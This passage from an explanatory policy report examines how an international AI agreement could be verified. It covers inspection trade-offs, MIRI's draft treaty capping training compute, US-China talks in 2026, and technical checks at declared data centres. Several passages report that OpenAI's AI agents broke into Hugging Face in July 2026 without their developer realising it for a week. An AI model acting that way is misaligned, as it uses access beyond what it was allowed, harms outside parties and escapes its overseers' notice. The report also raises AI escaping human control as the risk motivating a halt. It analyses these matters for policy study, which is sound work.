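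Governments may also know about a violation and keep quiet. The National Institute for Public Policy (2026), an American think tank sceptical of arms control, argues that the US government typically avoids publicising violations to protect the negotiating process. The private handling of Pasechnik's revelations and the slow public accusation over the 9M729 support this. But President Reagan denounced the Krasnoyarsk radar within months, and American officials accused Iraq in 2003 of having weapons it had already destroyed. Counting accusations can therefore overstate or understate the number of violations.

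### Why governments refuse the inspections they need

*Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) explains why governments so often reject inspections that could expose secret cheating. Inspectors who can confirm that a military base holds no banned weapons will also learn how to attack the base. An agreement therefore has to make cheating visible without making the inspected country easier to defeat.

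In their model, country B could build a new weapon in secret and country A wants to stop it. Each round of secret work costs B an amount k and succeeds with probability λ. If the work succeeds, B gains G, and everyone learns about the weapon. If it has not succeeded yet, A notices it with probability τ. By avoiding an arms race or a war, the two countries save a value S, which A can offer to B as a reward for complying. B loses the reward when A finds out. Leaving aside the discount on future payoffs, B will comply if

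[λ + τ(1 − λ)] × S ≥ λG − k.

The left side is the reward times the chance of losing it, and the right side is the expected profit from cheating. If λ = 0.2, S = 10, G = 30 and k = 1, the right side is 5, so A needs at least a 37.5 percent chance of noticing. If the weapon is more valuable and G = 45, A needs a 75 percent chance. The two countries can make an agreement without inspectors if satellites and spies give A a high enough chance, but otherwise B has to let inspectors in.

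Inspections can also reveal so much about B that A would rather attack or outbuild it than keep the agreement. Suppose this happens once A's chance of noticing cheating passes 50 percent. The countries could still agree on the less valuable weapon, with inspections that give A a chance between 37.5 and 50 percent, but not on the more valuable one, even though that agreement would leave both better off. This makes an agreement on AI harder to reach, because a technology that promises a decisive advantage requires very intrusive inspections.

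The model implies that if inspections revealed only whether a country was complying, the two countries could always reach an agreement, however tempted B was to cheat. A would see any violation at once and respond as it would have without an agreement, and until then both countries would save the cost of competing.

That conclusion depends on A being as ready to respond under the agreement as without it. During a long pause in AI development, A might lose its best researchers and let its data centres age, so it could be slower to respond when B broke out. The model also assumes that inspectors sometimes miss violations but never raise false alarms, which makes inspection look more reliable than it is.

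Coe and Vaynman test the idea on three periods of military competition. One is Iraq in the 1990s, where Saddam Hussein obstructed inspectors even after he had suspended his weapons programmes, because he believed that the United States would use what they learned to overthrow him. Outsiders reasonably took the obstruction as a sign that the programmes were continuing. Between the world wars, Britain resisted inspections that would have exposed its military weakness, while France would not trust Germany without them. The great powers did agree to limit large warships, which their spies could count in the shipyards.

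The three periods account for almost 40 percent of the world's military spending over the last two centuries, so the trade-off was present in some very large failures. But three hand-picked periods cannot show how often it was the deciding factor.

### Missiles, biology and AI compute

The severity of the trade-off depends partly on the technology. *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) uses two variables. Distinguishability is how easily an outsider can tell military use from civilian use, and it determines how much monitoring an agreement needs. Integration is how widely a country's armed forces and its economy use the technology, and it determines how many other secrets the monitoring could expose. The paper scores 24 military technologies, some in more than one period. The table gives a selection.

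| Technology | Distinguishable? | Integration (military / civilian) | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long-range rockets, 1944–1970 | No | Low / low | Talks failed |
| Long-range rockets, from 1970 | Yes | Low / low | Treaties |
| Nuclear technology | No | Low / low | Treaty with intrusive inspections |
| Chemical technology | No | Low / high | Treaty with intrusive inspections |
| Biological technology, from 1953 | No | Low / high | Treaty without verification |
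| Satellites and spacecraft, from 1970 | No | High / high | No agreement on anti-satellite weapons |

Limits are hardest to enforce on a technology whose military and civilian uses are hard to tell apart and which is widespread in both the military and the civilian economy. Vaynman and Volpe call this combination the "dead zone", because the necessary inspections would reveal too much. For example, a spacecraft that can dock with a satellite to repair it can also wreck it. In 1984 the Reagan administration told Congress that nobody could verify a complete ban on anti-satellite weapons, and that the information revealed by inspecting satellites could pose an unacceptable risk.

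Chemical and biological technology have the same scores in the table, but Vaynman and Volpe put biology in the dead zone and chemistry in a more hopeful category. Their detailed case studies may justify this, but knowing which treaty got inspectors may also have influenced the sorting. The difference also suggests that politics and timing matter as well as the scores. In a later book, Vaynman argues that changes of leadership and domestic unrest can open the way to an agreement.

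The history of rockets is more encouraging, because missiles and space rockets became easier to tell apart. In the early 1960s, the Soviet Union launched spacecraft and tested missiles with the same boosters from the same pads. When the United States proposed a freeze on missiles, it wanted to inspect both missile sites and space launch sites, and the Soviet Union refused. By the early 1970s, missiles were in underground silos and space rockets had grown much larger, so American analysts could distinguish them in photographs. The medium-range missiles covered by the INF Treaty were also distinguishable from civilian rockets, but the armed forces used them in more ways, and both governments worried about what inspectors would see. They agreed to intrusive inspections that would end on a set date.

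Vaynman and Volpe put AI systems in the dead zone because any sign of military purpose is hidden in the software and the same methods are spreading through the armed forces and the economy. They did not score AI compute because they excluded components such as microprocessors.

Of their two variables, integration is high for compute, since one data centre may serve banks, hospitals and an army. The other, distinguishability, depends on what the agreement limits. Rules about the purpose of a training run would be in the dead zone, because the chips look the same whatever they compute. A limit on the number of chips at one site does not require anyone to know their purpose, so it would put compute closer to warships, which are also highly integrated but can be counted by spies from outside. A ceiling on the size of training runs is in between, because inspectors would have to tell one large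 run from many smaller jobs.

For technologies in the dead zone, Vaynman and Volpe recommend letting countries have them but regulating their use. They admit that other countries could then respond only after the damage was done. Responding late may be tolerable for an attack on one satellite, but it is useless against an AI system that could escape human control.

### Who inspects whom

An agreement also has to specify whose inspectors will do the work. Andersson Sundén and colleagues used an arms control database at Uppsala University to examine 99 compliance mechanisms in 33 treaties from 1959 to 2015. In treaties between two countries, the parties inspected each other 95 percent of the time, and 4.9 percent of mechanisms used inspectors from an international organisation. In treaties with more members, 47.4 percent of mechanisms used inspectors from an international organisation.

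The reason is largely practical. Two governments can arrange visits to each other's bases, but 100 governments would have 4,950 pairs to organise. An international staff's findings are also harder to dismiss as propaganda, though Russia has dismissed the OPCW's. International inspectors used remote monitoring, such as cameras and sensors, eight to nine times as often as national ones. Andersson Sundén and colleagues therefore propose a permanent AI inspectorate that would monitor computing continuously. Unusual activity would automatically trigger an on-site challenge inspection, so no government would have to make an accusation.

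The Uppsala figures come from a two-day research sprint, and they show what negotiators chose, which may differ from what worked best. They still suggest that an agreement between only the United States and China would resemble the missile treaties, with Americans and Chinese visiting each other's sites.

Recruiting inspectors would be a problem under either model. The same researchers estimate that international weapons inspectors earn $80,000 to $130,000 a year, while senior engineers at frontier AI companies may earn between $500,000 and $3 million. The Acheson-Lilienthal report raised a similar concern in 1946.

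### Whether a state project would be harder to watch

A single, honestly declared government AI project would be cheaper to monitor than several companies, because foreign inspectors would only need to study one set of sites, one budget and one group of senior scientists.

Government ownership makes the transparency-security trade-off worse. Coe and Vaynman expect inspections to be least threatening where civilian firms own the sites and a free press already reports on them. A military-run site is more likely to contain secrets unrelated to the agreement. Moving frontier AI from a company's data centre to a military one could therefore lead a government to refuse inspections it would otherwise accept.

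A government also has more power over its staff than a company does. In 1992 the chemist Vil Mirzayanov revealed that Russia had developed a new family of nerve agents. The authorities arrested him and put him on trial for disclosing state secrets, and dropped the case only in 1994. Mordechai Vanunu, a technician who gave a British newspaper photographs of Israel's nuclear weapons plant in 1986, spent 18 years in prison.

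The Soviet biological programme gives a rough idea of how rarely insiders talk. If about 3,000 specialists understood its purpose, they had worked a combined total of some 45,000 person-years by the time Pasechnik defected in 1989. At that rate, a secret AI project known to 500 people would have about a 1 percent chance of a senior member defecting in a given year. One defection is very little evidence, and today's AI researchers travel and change jobs far more than Soviet scientists could. Even if they were 20 times as likely to talk, a nine-month training run would probably finish before a senior member defected.

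Private companies find it harder to keep secrets than state-run projects do. Their staff publish papers, move to competitors and talk to journalists, and their customers notice when something goes wrong. Hugging Face disclosed the attack by OpenAI's agents before OpenAI had worked out that it was responsible. Companies do try to silence people, and until Vox exposed the practice in 2024, OpenAI could take back the vested equity of former employees who refused to sign a promise not to criticise it. Private ownership also makes less difference to secrecy where the state can put pressure on the owner. The Information reported in 2025 that some staff at DeepSeek, a private company, had to hand over their passports.

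Private firms have also helped governments to cheat. A Malaysian company made the centrifuge parts that officials found on the ship to Libya in 2003, and said it had not known what they were for. Several German companies sold Iraq equipment for its centrifuge and chemical weapons programmes. Suppliers may not recognise an order from a secret weapons programme, and the profit gives them a reason not to ask what the goods are for.

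Yet the same suppliers also leaked information. Paul Henderson ran Matrix Churchill, a British company that sold Iraq machine tools suitable for making weapons parts, and he told British intelligence about his customers. Urs Tinner, a Swiss engineer in the Khan network, said he had worked for the CIA. A state AI project would also have to buy chips, transformers and cooling equipment, so foreign intelligence agencies could question its suppliers even if nobody in the laboratory talked. They would find it much harder to watch a government that made everything itself.

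### Legal protection for AI whistleblowers

California's SB 53 has protected some employees of frontier AI developers since January 2026. A developer may not punish employees who work on its most serious safety risks for reporting a substantial danger of catastrophe or a breach of the law. They can report to the state's attorney general, a federal authority or certain people inside the company. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel. The law gives less protection to other employees and to anyone who goes to a newspaper. The European Union's general whistleblower law has covered reports of AI Act breaches since August 2026. A bill that Senator Chuck Grassley introduced in May 2025 would protect AI workers throughout the United States.

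Employees of a classified American project could take a complaint to an inspector general or, through set procedures, to the intelligence committees in Congress, and the law forbids reprisals for doing so. But those officials might already know about and approve of a secret training run. An employee who told foreign inspectors could go to prison under the Espionage Act.

None of these American or European laws was written for a treaty. SB 53 does not mention an international inspectorate, so even an employee of a private company would have no clear protection for reporting a hidden training run to one. An AI agreement could require every member to make such reports legal. But a government that was secretly breaking the agreement might not honor its protections for informers either, so the employee would probably be safer reporting from abroad.

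## A draft treaty to halt superintelligence, and current US-China diplomacy

One draft treaty, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), would make such reports legal in every member country and offer asylum to the people who make them. MIRI is an American non-profit that wants governments to prevent the development of superintelligence. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) propose that the United States and China lead a worldwide halt until someone can build superintelligence safely, which they think could take decades. They are not experts in international law, and they describe many of their numbers as guesses, but including numbers lets anyone check whether the draft's limits would work together.

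### A council of two

The United States and China would be the first members of an Executive Council, and each would have a veto. The council would appoint the head of a technical body that tracks chips, organises monitoring and decides which research is too dangerous. In an emergency the head could tighten the limits at once, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless the council approved it.

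Other countries could join the treaty and attend a review conference every three years, but amendments would take effect as soon as the council agreed, without a wider vote. Scher and colleagues argue that this reflects who leads in AI and allows the rules to change quickly. Countries that joined could keep using AI chips under supervision, while members would refuse to sell chips to countries that stayed out.

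Taiwan makes most of the world's AI chips, but China would not accept it as a separate member. The draft's solution is modeled on nuclear safeguards. Taiwan is outside the NPT, but it lets the IAEA inspect its nuclear plants under an arrangement with the United States.

The draft defines superintelligence as AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. Nobody could safely test an AI for that ability, so the draft treats any unauthorised training above its limits as an attempt to build superintelligence. The Acheson-Lilienthal report took the same approach to uranium mines.

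### How the thresholds fit the number of chips

The draft bans any training run above 10²⁴ FLOP. For a run between 10²² and 10²⁴, the developer must show the technical body all its code and data and use only approved methods. The developer also needs written permission from American and Chinese inspectors at the site, so either country could stop a medium-sized run in the other. Smaller runs need no permission. The ceiling is lower, at 10²³, for further training of a model that existed when the treaty began. The technical body could allow exceptions, such as for self-driving cars or medicine.

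These limits are strict. California's SB 53 regulates models trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP, a hundred times the level at which the draft would ban training. Training the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1, which anyone can download, took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, so the draft would have prohibited it.

The draft would also require anyone with chips equivalent to more than 16 H100s, in one place or connected to each other, to keep them at a monitored site. Owners could still use them remotely for permitted work. In 2025, 16 H100s cost about $500,000, so the rule would affect few individuals.

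The speed and power use of an H100 help explain why 16 chips go with these thresholds. An H100 can perform about 990 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers. If a developer achieves half of that, each chip performs about 5 × 10¹⁴ operations per second, slightly more than in the earlier examples. Each chip draws 700 watts, and doubling that to allow for cooling and other equipment gives about 1.4 kilowatts per chip.

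| H100s | Power | Time to 10²² FLOP | Time to 10²⁴ FLOP | Time to 10²⁶ FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 22 kW | 2 weeks | 4 years | 400 years |
| 100 | 140 kW | 2.3 days | 7.6 months | 63 years |
| 1,000 | 1.4 MW | 5.6 hours | 23 days | 6.3 years |
| 10,000 | 14 MW | 33 minutes | 2.3 days | 7.6 months |
| 100,000 | 140 MW | 3.3 minutes | 5.6 hours | 23 days |

Someone with 16 unmonitored chips could run small experiments and pass the 10²² threshold in two weeks, but would need four years to reach the banned level. Scher and colleagues estimate half these times, about a week and two years, because they assume developers use 8-bit numbers, which an H100 processes twice as fast. Even if training took only two years, the model would be out of date by the time it was finished.

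The ceiling on further training fits the chip limit less well. Sixteen chips can perform 10²³ FLOP in under five months, so someone who had downloaded a strong older model could break that rule without owning enough chips to trigger an inspection.

A violator might also link many small groups of chips. For example, 63 groups of 16 chips (1,008 in total) would reach 10²⁴ operations in 23 days if they worked together efficiently. The draft therefore counts chips as one cluster if they work on the same task or if the links between them are much faster than an ordinary internet connection. It also restricts research on training across scattered sites.

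The table also shows that a violator needs fewer chips to break a stricter limit, which makes violations harder to detect. A violator who wants to finish within a year needs about 6,300 chips to reach 10²⁶ FLOP, but only 63 to reach 10²⁴. Those 63 chips would cost about $2 million and fit in a small room. A site with 100,000 chips uses as much electricity as a small city, but a site with 1,000 uses only as much as many hospitals and factories. Scher and colleagues think inspectors could find 10,000 chips in one place fairly easily, are unsure about 1,000, and expect groups of fewer than 100 to be quite difficult to find.

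Lowering the limit makes smaller training runs violations too, without making large ones harder to find. With 2025 methods, a secret run just above 10²⁴ FLOP would probably produce a model weaker than DeepSeek-R1, which would be unlikely to cause a disaster. The case for banning such runs depends on how much training methods improve.

### Why a limit on FLOP weakens over time

Developers keep finding ways to get the same performance from less compute, such as better model designs and training data. Scher and colleagues assume that the compute needed for a given level of performance falls by two-thirds every year. Their source is *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (2024), in which Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues studied models from 2012 to 2023. They found that the compute needed halved about every eight months, with a plausible range of five to 14 months.

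If algorithmic efficiency triples every year, then in a little over four years a run of 10²⁴ FLOP will be worth 10²⁶ of today's FLOP. Over the plausible range of efficiency growth, this could take anywhere from less than three years to almost eight. Cutting the limit tenfold therefore offsets about two years of algorithmic progress, but a violator would need only a tenth of the chips to break it.

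The chip limit would have to fall as well. After three years at this rate, one H100 could do more than 16 H100s can do now. Inspectors would eventually have to monitor home computers, which Scher and colleagues consider undesirable and perhaps impossible.

Progress can also come in jumps. The transformer, the model design behind today's chatbots, reduced the compute needed by a factor of about seven on its own. Another advance of that size could use up two years of a treaty's safety margin with little warning.

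A more recent study, *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), suggests that a strict limit might hold up better than this. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues tested important innovations from the same period in small experiments and found that they explained less than a tenfold gain, while the earlier research implied a total gain of about 22,000-fold. They concluded that much of the gain, especially from the transformer, appears only in large training runs. If so, developers legally limited to small runs would benefit less from new algorithms, and a ban at 10²⁴ would weaken more slowly than one at 10²⁶. But the study covers past inventions, and researchers working under a treaty would have a new reason to look for methods that work well at small scale.

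The draft counts compute used after the main training run if it changes the model's weights, as in reinforcement learning, where a model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever worked. But a finished model can also do better if it reasons for longer, uses software tools, or makes several attempts and picks the best. A limit on training doesn't cover these methods, because they don't change the weights. Davidson, Denain and colleagues reviewed such techniques, along with some forms of extra training that use little compute, in *AI Capabilities Can Be Significantly Improved Without Expensive Retraining* (2023). Most improved test results as much as a fivefold increase in training compute would have, and some as much as a twentyfold increase would have. The review predates OpenAI's first reasoning models, released in 2024, so its figures may be too low for current systems.

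A developer can combine these gains without breaking the limit. Suppose it trains a model at the legal limit of 10²⁴ FLOP two years from now and then uses a technique worth a factor of five. If the gains multiply, the model will perform like one trained today with 10²⁴ × 9 × 5 = 4.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, at least on tasks where the technique helps.

### Restrictions on research and the conditions for lifting them

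For this reason the draft restricts research as well as training. The restrictions cover:

- better methods for training general-purpose AI
- training across many scattered sites
- kinds of AI other than machine learning
- better ways to manufacture AI chips
- faster or more efficient chip designs

The technical body would ban some of this work and monitor the rest. Members could not fund, publish or teach the banned part. Research on particular applications, such as diagnosing diseases or discovering drugs, would stay legal if it did not make AI more capable in general.

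Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies employ about 5,000 technical staff, and that only hundreds of people are critical to frontier development. They suggest that American and Chinese officials interview researchers, track where they work and place auditors in some organisations. These measures might expose a large project but, as the draft's commentary acknowledges, they would be much less likely to expose a few people trying out a new kind of AI on ordinary computers.

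The halt has no end date. The conditions for lifting it might include several years of success in solving problems in alignment (getting AI to pursue its developers' goals). Experts would also have to agree that methods for aligning superintelligence work. Governments would need strong controls against misuse and the spread of dangerous models, and a cautious, internationally monitored project would do the development. World leaders might add conditions about unemployment or the concentration of power.

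These conditions are vague, and the draft does not name anyone to judge whether the world has met them. Since the council decides by consensus, either the United States or China could keep the halt in place after the other thought it safe to end. The required record may also be difficult to build during the halt. Researchers could study existing models, but success with those might not carry over to a superintelligence. The technical body might also restrict better methods of controlling models, because they often make the models more useful too.

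### Objections and the authors' replies

Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the US and China lack the political will to sign the treaty, but expect that to change once leaders understand the danger. They argue that even a 10 percent chance of human extinction would justify the treaty.

This reply has some merit. In Coe and Vaynman's model of arms control, the temptation to cheat depends on what a successful violation is worth. A government that expected superintelligence to kill its citizens would see nothing to gain from building it, so even weak monitoring would be enough. But a government that thought it could control superintelligence would expect to gain enormously, and would be the most likely to cheat. The treaty therefore needs very good verification unless both governments believe superintelligence would kill their citizens, and experts disagree about whether it would.

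Scher and colleagues argue against waiting to stop until the danger is clearer, as some critics prefer, because nobody can reliably predict when a dangerous ability will appear. They also argue that once a dangerous model exists, governments have to control how people use it as well as what they train, which requires more intrusive monitoring. The draft lets people keep running existing models because, in 2025, Scher and colleagues thought this would not obviously do much to advance superintelligence. That already looks less safe than it did, because the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 needed no new training run to do it, and a ban on larger training runs would leave models like those in service.

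Another objection is that the treaty would restrict the freedom to do research. The authors dislike these restrictions but say that a limit on compute would fail without them. Their main precedent is the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, which made information about atomic weapons secret by default, even when a private citizen had worked it out. This precedent is legally uncertain. In 1979 the US government tried to stop the magazine *The Progressive* from publishing an article about the hydrogen bomb, but dropped the case before the Supreme Court could decide whether such secrecy violates free speech. AI research would also be harder to contain, because much more of it is already public and far more people understand it.

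Tracking researchers and monitoring computers could also help an authoritarian government. Scher and colleagues reply that a race to superintelligence would be worse, because it might leave between one and ten people in control of the most powerful technology ever made. Their reply assumes that somebody can control a superintelligence, which they elsewhere consider unlikely under current methods, but it is a fair answer to critics who think control is possible.

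The halt would also sacrifice much of the good that better AI could do, a loss the authors accept. People could keep using existing models, and companies could still develop narrow ones for medicine or industry. But many useful specialised tools are adapted from general models, so stopping work on better general models would slow the development of these tools too.

A shorter pause would have smaller downsides, and some AI companies hope to use AI to speed up alignment research. Scher and colleagues doubt that early systems would be both capable enough to solve the problem and safe enough to trust with it. They say a five-year pause might reduce the risk substantially but might not be long enough. Scher and colleagues prefer to plan for a halt lasting decades, since leaders could end it early. In practice, both governments would have to agree to do so.

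Many American critics would object that China would cheat. Scher and colleagues expect each government to suspect the other of hiding chips, so they propose that both use their own intelligence agencies and receive everything the technical body learns. Neither would then have to take the other's word. The arrangement resembles the American-Soviet missile treaties, which worked fairly well even though the two governments distrusted each other.

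The draft has a serious gap, because a challenge inspection needs the approval of both council members. China and the United States could therefore each veto inspections of their own sites. The Chemical Weapons Convention gives no single country such a veto. The draft also allows foreign inspectors less access to sensitive sites such as military data centres. A government could claim weaker inspection of its frontier AI work, which most needs watching, by moving it into a military project.

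Even with perfect monitoring, a country could break out of the treaty using the chips the draft lets it keep. If everyone destroyed their chips and chip factories, a violator might need a decade or more to rebuild, but the world would lose the use of existing AI. Scher and colleagues would instead let the council cap chip production to prevent stockpiling.

The draft requires 12 months' notice of withdrawal, longer than the notice required under the NPT or the INF Treaty. During that year, the departing country would have to remove its large groups of chips or permanently disable them. A government leaving to build superintelligence would have little reason to comply. The paper mentions stronger options, such as switches that would let each country shut off the other's chips.

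### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

The draft includes a plan for reaching the treaty in stages, starting with declarations and communication between the US and Chinese governments. The two governments took some of those early steps in 2026, although neither has endorsed the draft or its aim.

President Trump hosted Xi Jinping in Washington in late September. They agreed to hold a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and to set up a channel for communicating about serious AI incidents, according to a White House fact sheet described by Berkowitz (2026) in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*. It was unclear what counts as an incident or what each side would have to tell the other. China's account also mentioned the dialogue and the channel, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*.

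Trump ruled out a slowdown on the day the two governments announced these results, saying the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes." He also said he did not want to open up American AI to China, because the United States was at least a year ahead. Scher and colleagues estimated in 2025 that a pause by the United States alone would let a Chinese company catch up in about six months. By either estimate, agreeing to a halt would mean giving up a lead, which makes US consent harder to win.

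On 10 November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent spoke in New York about relations with China. According to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), he expected the two countries to exchange good practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping humans in command. He also said the dialogue should prevent misunderstandings between the two systems, and warned against illusions about their differences. Shared testing methods could help later, because governments that agree on how to measure a dangerous ability will find it easier to negotiate about it. But Bessent did not propose that either country hold back a model that failed a test.

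Trump and Xi met again on 19 November, in Shenzhen. Xi called for more coordination on AI safety and said that AI must always remain under human control, according to *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times. *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row*, in The Straits Times, reports that the Chinese account of the meeting included a promise of more cooperation on AI.

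The most specific commitment concerns military use of AI. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) reports that Bessent told CNBC the leaders had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions involving AI, and that AI should not carry out major military actions autonomously. This principle covers how armed forces use AI and would not restrict what anyone trains. It resembles a 2024 understanding between the two countries that humans should control decisions to use nuclear weapons.

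During the same trip, Trump told the APEC summit that the United States opposed and would not allow any global regulation that might restrain AI, according to Interfax-Ukraine's *Трамп на саміті АТЕС виступив проти глобального регулювання ШІ* (2026). He said AI was almost entirely good but had some bad elements that needed careful management.

| | MIRI's draft treaty | US-China outcomes reported by late November 2026 |
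|---|---|---|
| Training | Ban above 10²⁴ FLOP, permission needed from 10²² | No limit |
| Chips | Monitoring of any group above 16 H100-equivalents | No agreed limit |
| Research | Bans and monitoring | No restriction |
| Military use | No separate rule | Humans take part in decisions, according to Bessent |
| Communication | Declarations and shared monitoring data | A dialogue and an incident channel |
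| Verification | Inspectors from both countries, intelligence and whistleblowers | None |
| Enforcement | Sanctions, with force as a last resort | None |

The two governments have partly carried out the first two stages of the draft's plan. The second stage calls for secure communication between senior officials, and the incident channel provides some of that. It also calls for each country to disclose its most important AI systems and data centres confidentially every year, and to give notice of major training runs. The reported outcomes include neither the disclosures nor the notice. Giving notice would be a natural next step, since it need not slow anyone down and would give both governments practice in checking each other's claims.

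The incident channel could still prevent a crisis. If American AI agents broke into a Chinese company as OpenAI's broke into Hugging Face, Beijing might mistake it for a deliberate attack, and a quick explanation would help. But OpenAI needed a week to work out that its own agents were responsible, and Washington could not have explained the incident before then. The channel also depends on honesty, because Beijing could not independently check the explanation.

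Berkowitz notes that some people compare the channel to the Cold War "red telephone". Washington and Moscow set up their hotline in 1963 and signed their first limits on long-range missiles nine years later. That would be too long a wait for a government that expects superintelligence within a few years. Trump and Xi were due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*. Their governments were still arguing over new American restrictions on China's remote use of advanced chips.

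## Inspecting declared data centres

Daley's test case is an agreement that goes further, under which the United States and China would declare every training run above a threshold in advance. It would not cap what anyone could train, but a run above the threshold would be illegal unless its owner had declared it and allowed monitoring. Each government would get warning of what its rival was building. Daley thinks both might want this if neither expects a small lead to become permanent.

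Suppose the owner of a Chinese site with 20,000 chips declares that it will use 15,000 of them to train one model for 200 days and the other 5,000 to answer customers' questions. If each chip achieves 4 × 10¹⁴ operations per second, the training run will use about 10²⁶ FLOP. American inspectors want to know whether the declaration is true, and Chinese inspectors want to know the same about American sites.

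*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp et al., 2025) divides the inspectors' job into four questions: whether the chips did the declared work, whether that work followed the rules, whether the same chips also did anything undeclared, and whether the country has other large groups of chips that it has not declared. Inspectors at a declared site can do little about the last question. A government that wants to cheat will choose the violation that inspectors are least likely to notice. If they would notice three kinds of violation 90 percent of the time but the fourth only 20 percent of the time, the system is about 20 percent effective.

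### Counting the chips

The owner gives the inspectors a list of every AI chip at the site, with its serial number and position. The inspectors pick serial numbers at random and ask to see those chips. If 1 percent of the listed chips are missing, checking 300 gives a 95 percent chance of finding at least one missing chip. The inspectors also look for unlisted chips and install cameras to record anything that leaves between visits.

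Counting chips can show where they are, but not what they are used for. Scher and Thiergart (2024) judge in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, an earlier review for MIRI, that governments could start such inspections immediately. In *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance*, Krawec (2026) examines 24 tools used by nuclear inspectors and rates the AI version of their inventory lists as hard to introduce soon, because no international body has the power to demand the lists. A treaty could create such a body, so the three researchers do not really disagree about the technology.

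Inspectors could also restrict the 5,000 chips that serve customers. Scher and Thiergart suggest dividing such chips into groups of, for example, 128, with fast links inside each group and slow links between groups. The groups could still answer questions, because text uses little bandwidth, but they could not exchange data fast enough to train a large model together efficiently. Inspectors would have to check the cables but would not need to see any code, which would protect customers' secrets. However, these checks would not reveal whether customers were using a model for something the agreement forbids.

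### Records that the owner cannot change later

The inspectors also need a record of what the other 15,000 chips did. The owner would keep its training code, data and checkpoints (copies of the model saved during training), and would not want to give them to a rival. It could instead send the inspectors a cryptographic commitment for each file, which is a short string of characters calculated from the file's contents. The string does not reveal the file, but changing a single letter in the file would produce a different string. If the owner later shows the file to an auditor, the auditor can use the string to check whether it is the original.

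Commitments stop the owner from changing its records later, but the records may be false from the start. They would be more convincing if the chips produced them automatically. Some AI chips already have a security feature called confidential computing, which lets two parties run an agreed program on their combined data without seeing each other's part. The chip then signs the result. Britain's AI Security Institute has used this in a pilot with Anthropic and OpenMined to run confidential safety tests.

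The partners in that pilot were cooperating, whereas a hostile government would have the chips in its own building and plenty of time to attack them. Baker and colleagues expect current versions of the technology to be hackable, citing Intel's count of 55 vulnerabilities found in 2024 in its own and AMD's versions of this and related technology. Manufacturers often cannot fix such flaws in chips they have already sold, and replacing 4 million chips at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion. Each country would also have to trust chips that its rival might have designed.

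### Comparing network traffic and power use with the declared work

Inspectors can avoid having to trust the AI chips by using a separate monitoring device. A network tap copies the data passing through a cable, so inspectors can compare the traffic with the declared work. During training, chips constantly exchange large updates to the model, while customers' questions and answers are mostly short pieces of text. To protect secrets, the tap would send inspectors only cryptographic commitments to the traffic. The owner would store the traffic itself and show inspectors any part they selected.

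Taps between individual chips would reveal the most, but Baker and colleagues warn that manufacturers would have to redesign some of the hardware that connects the chips. Taps further from the chips are easier to install but reveal less.

*Verification for International AI Governance*, an Oxford report by Harack, Trager and colleagues, favours dedicated devices of this sort over new features inside AI chips. A device with one narrow job does not need the most advanced manufacturing, so rival governments could make it together. The researchers think engineers might design, build and install such hardware in as little as several months. But they say nobody knows how difficult or expensive it would be to do this at scale, so that estimate looks like a best case.

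Inspectors could also measure power use, estimate the site's total computing from it, and subtract the declared work. In the example, 20,000 chips running for 200 days provide 4 million chip-days of computing. If the estimate is off by 5 percent, inspectors cannot account for up to 200,000 chip-days, or about 7 × 10²⁴ FLOP. This is 7 percent of a 10²⁶ FLOP threshold, so the site could not hide a second run of that size within the error. But it is seven times the 10²⁴ FLOP ceiling in MIRI's draft treaty, so a stricter limit requires much better measurements at declared sites.

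### Repeating part of the training

The most direct way to check a declared training run is to repeat some of it. Auditors take one checkpoint, run the declared code on the declared data and see whether they get the next checkpoint. They choose which parts to repeat only after the owner has committed to the files.

Suppose the owner saves a checkpoint every four hours, which divides the run into 1,200 segments. If 5 percent of the segments differ from what the owner declared, repeating 60 random ones gives the auditors about a 95 percent chance of catching at least one. Repeating 60 segments takes 5 percent as much computing as the original run, or 750 chips working for the full 200 days. Saving checkpoints ten times as often would reduce this to 75 chips, because the auditors' confidence depends on how many segments they check, not how long each one is. But the owner would have to store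 ten times as many checkpoints.

This assumes that the auditors can recognise a false segment when they repeat it. Baker and colleagues warn that a dishonest owner might pass a simple version of the test, so auditors would need further checks. Repeating an honest segment may also give a slightly different result, because computers round numbers, so the order in which they add them can matter.

*A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification*, a 2026 working draft, describes a proof of concept, built by its author, that exactly reproduced the calculations of a small language model producing text. Training is harder to reproduce. In the discussion below the draft, the author suggests checking models in use first and auditing finished models until checks on training are ready. This would leave a serious gap in an agreement meant to give warning of training runs, because the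 audits would come after the runs had ended.

### Where the trusted machines would stand

The auditors need machines that both governments trust, because the tests use the owner's most valuable secrets. Harack and colleagues propose a neutral data centre that the two governments would build and guard together. The Chinese owner would send its encrypted files, and the Americans would send their tests. The machines would check the files against the earlier commitments, run the tests and release only the verdict. The owner would not see the tests, so it could not prepare a model to pass them.

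The two governments would have to agree on where to put the neutral data centre, since the host government might seize it and perhaps the secrets inside. The Acheson-Lilienthal report of 1946 addressed a similar fear by proposing to spread atomic plants around the world.

The working draft instead proposes a sealed audit room inside the owner's building. It would contain at least three separate sets of computers, one trusted by each government and one by a third party, and nothing would leave the room unless their answers agreed. The secret files would stay on the owner's premises, but there would be many more rooms to guard. Arms control researchers have built simpler systems on this principle. One, called CIVET, analyses radiation from a nuclear warhead and shows inspectors only whether the warhead passes. But the draft quotes a review that found no accepted way to prove that an electronic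 system has no vulnerabilities.

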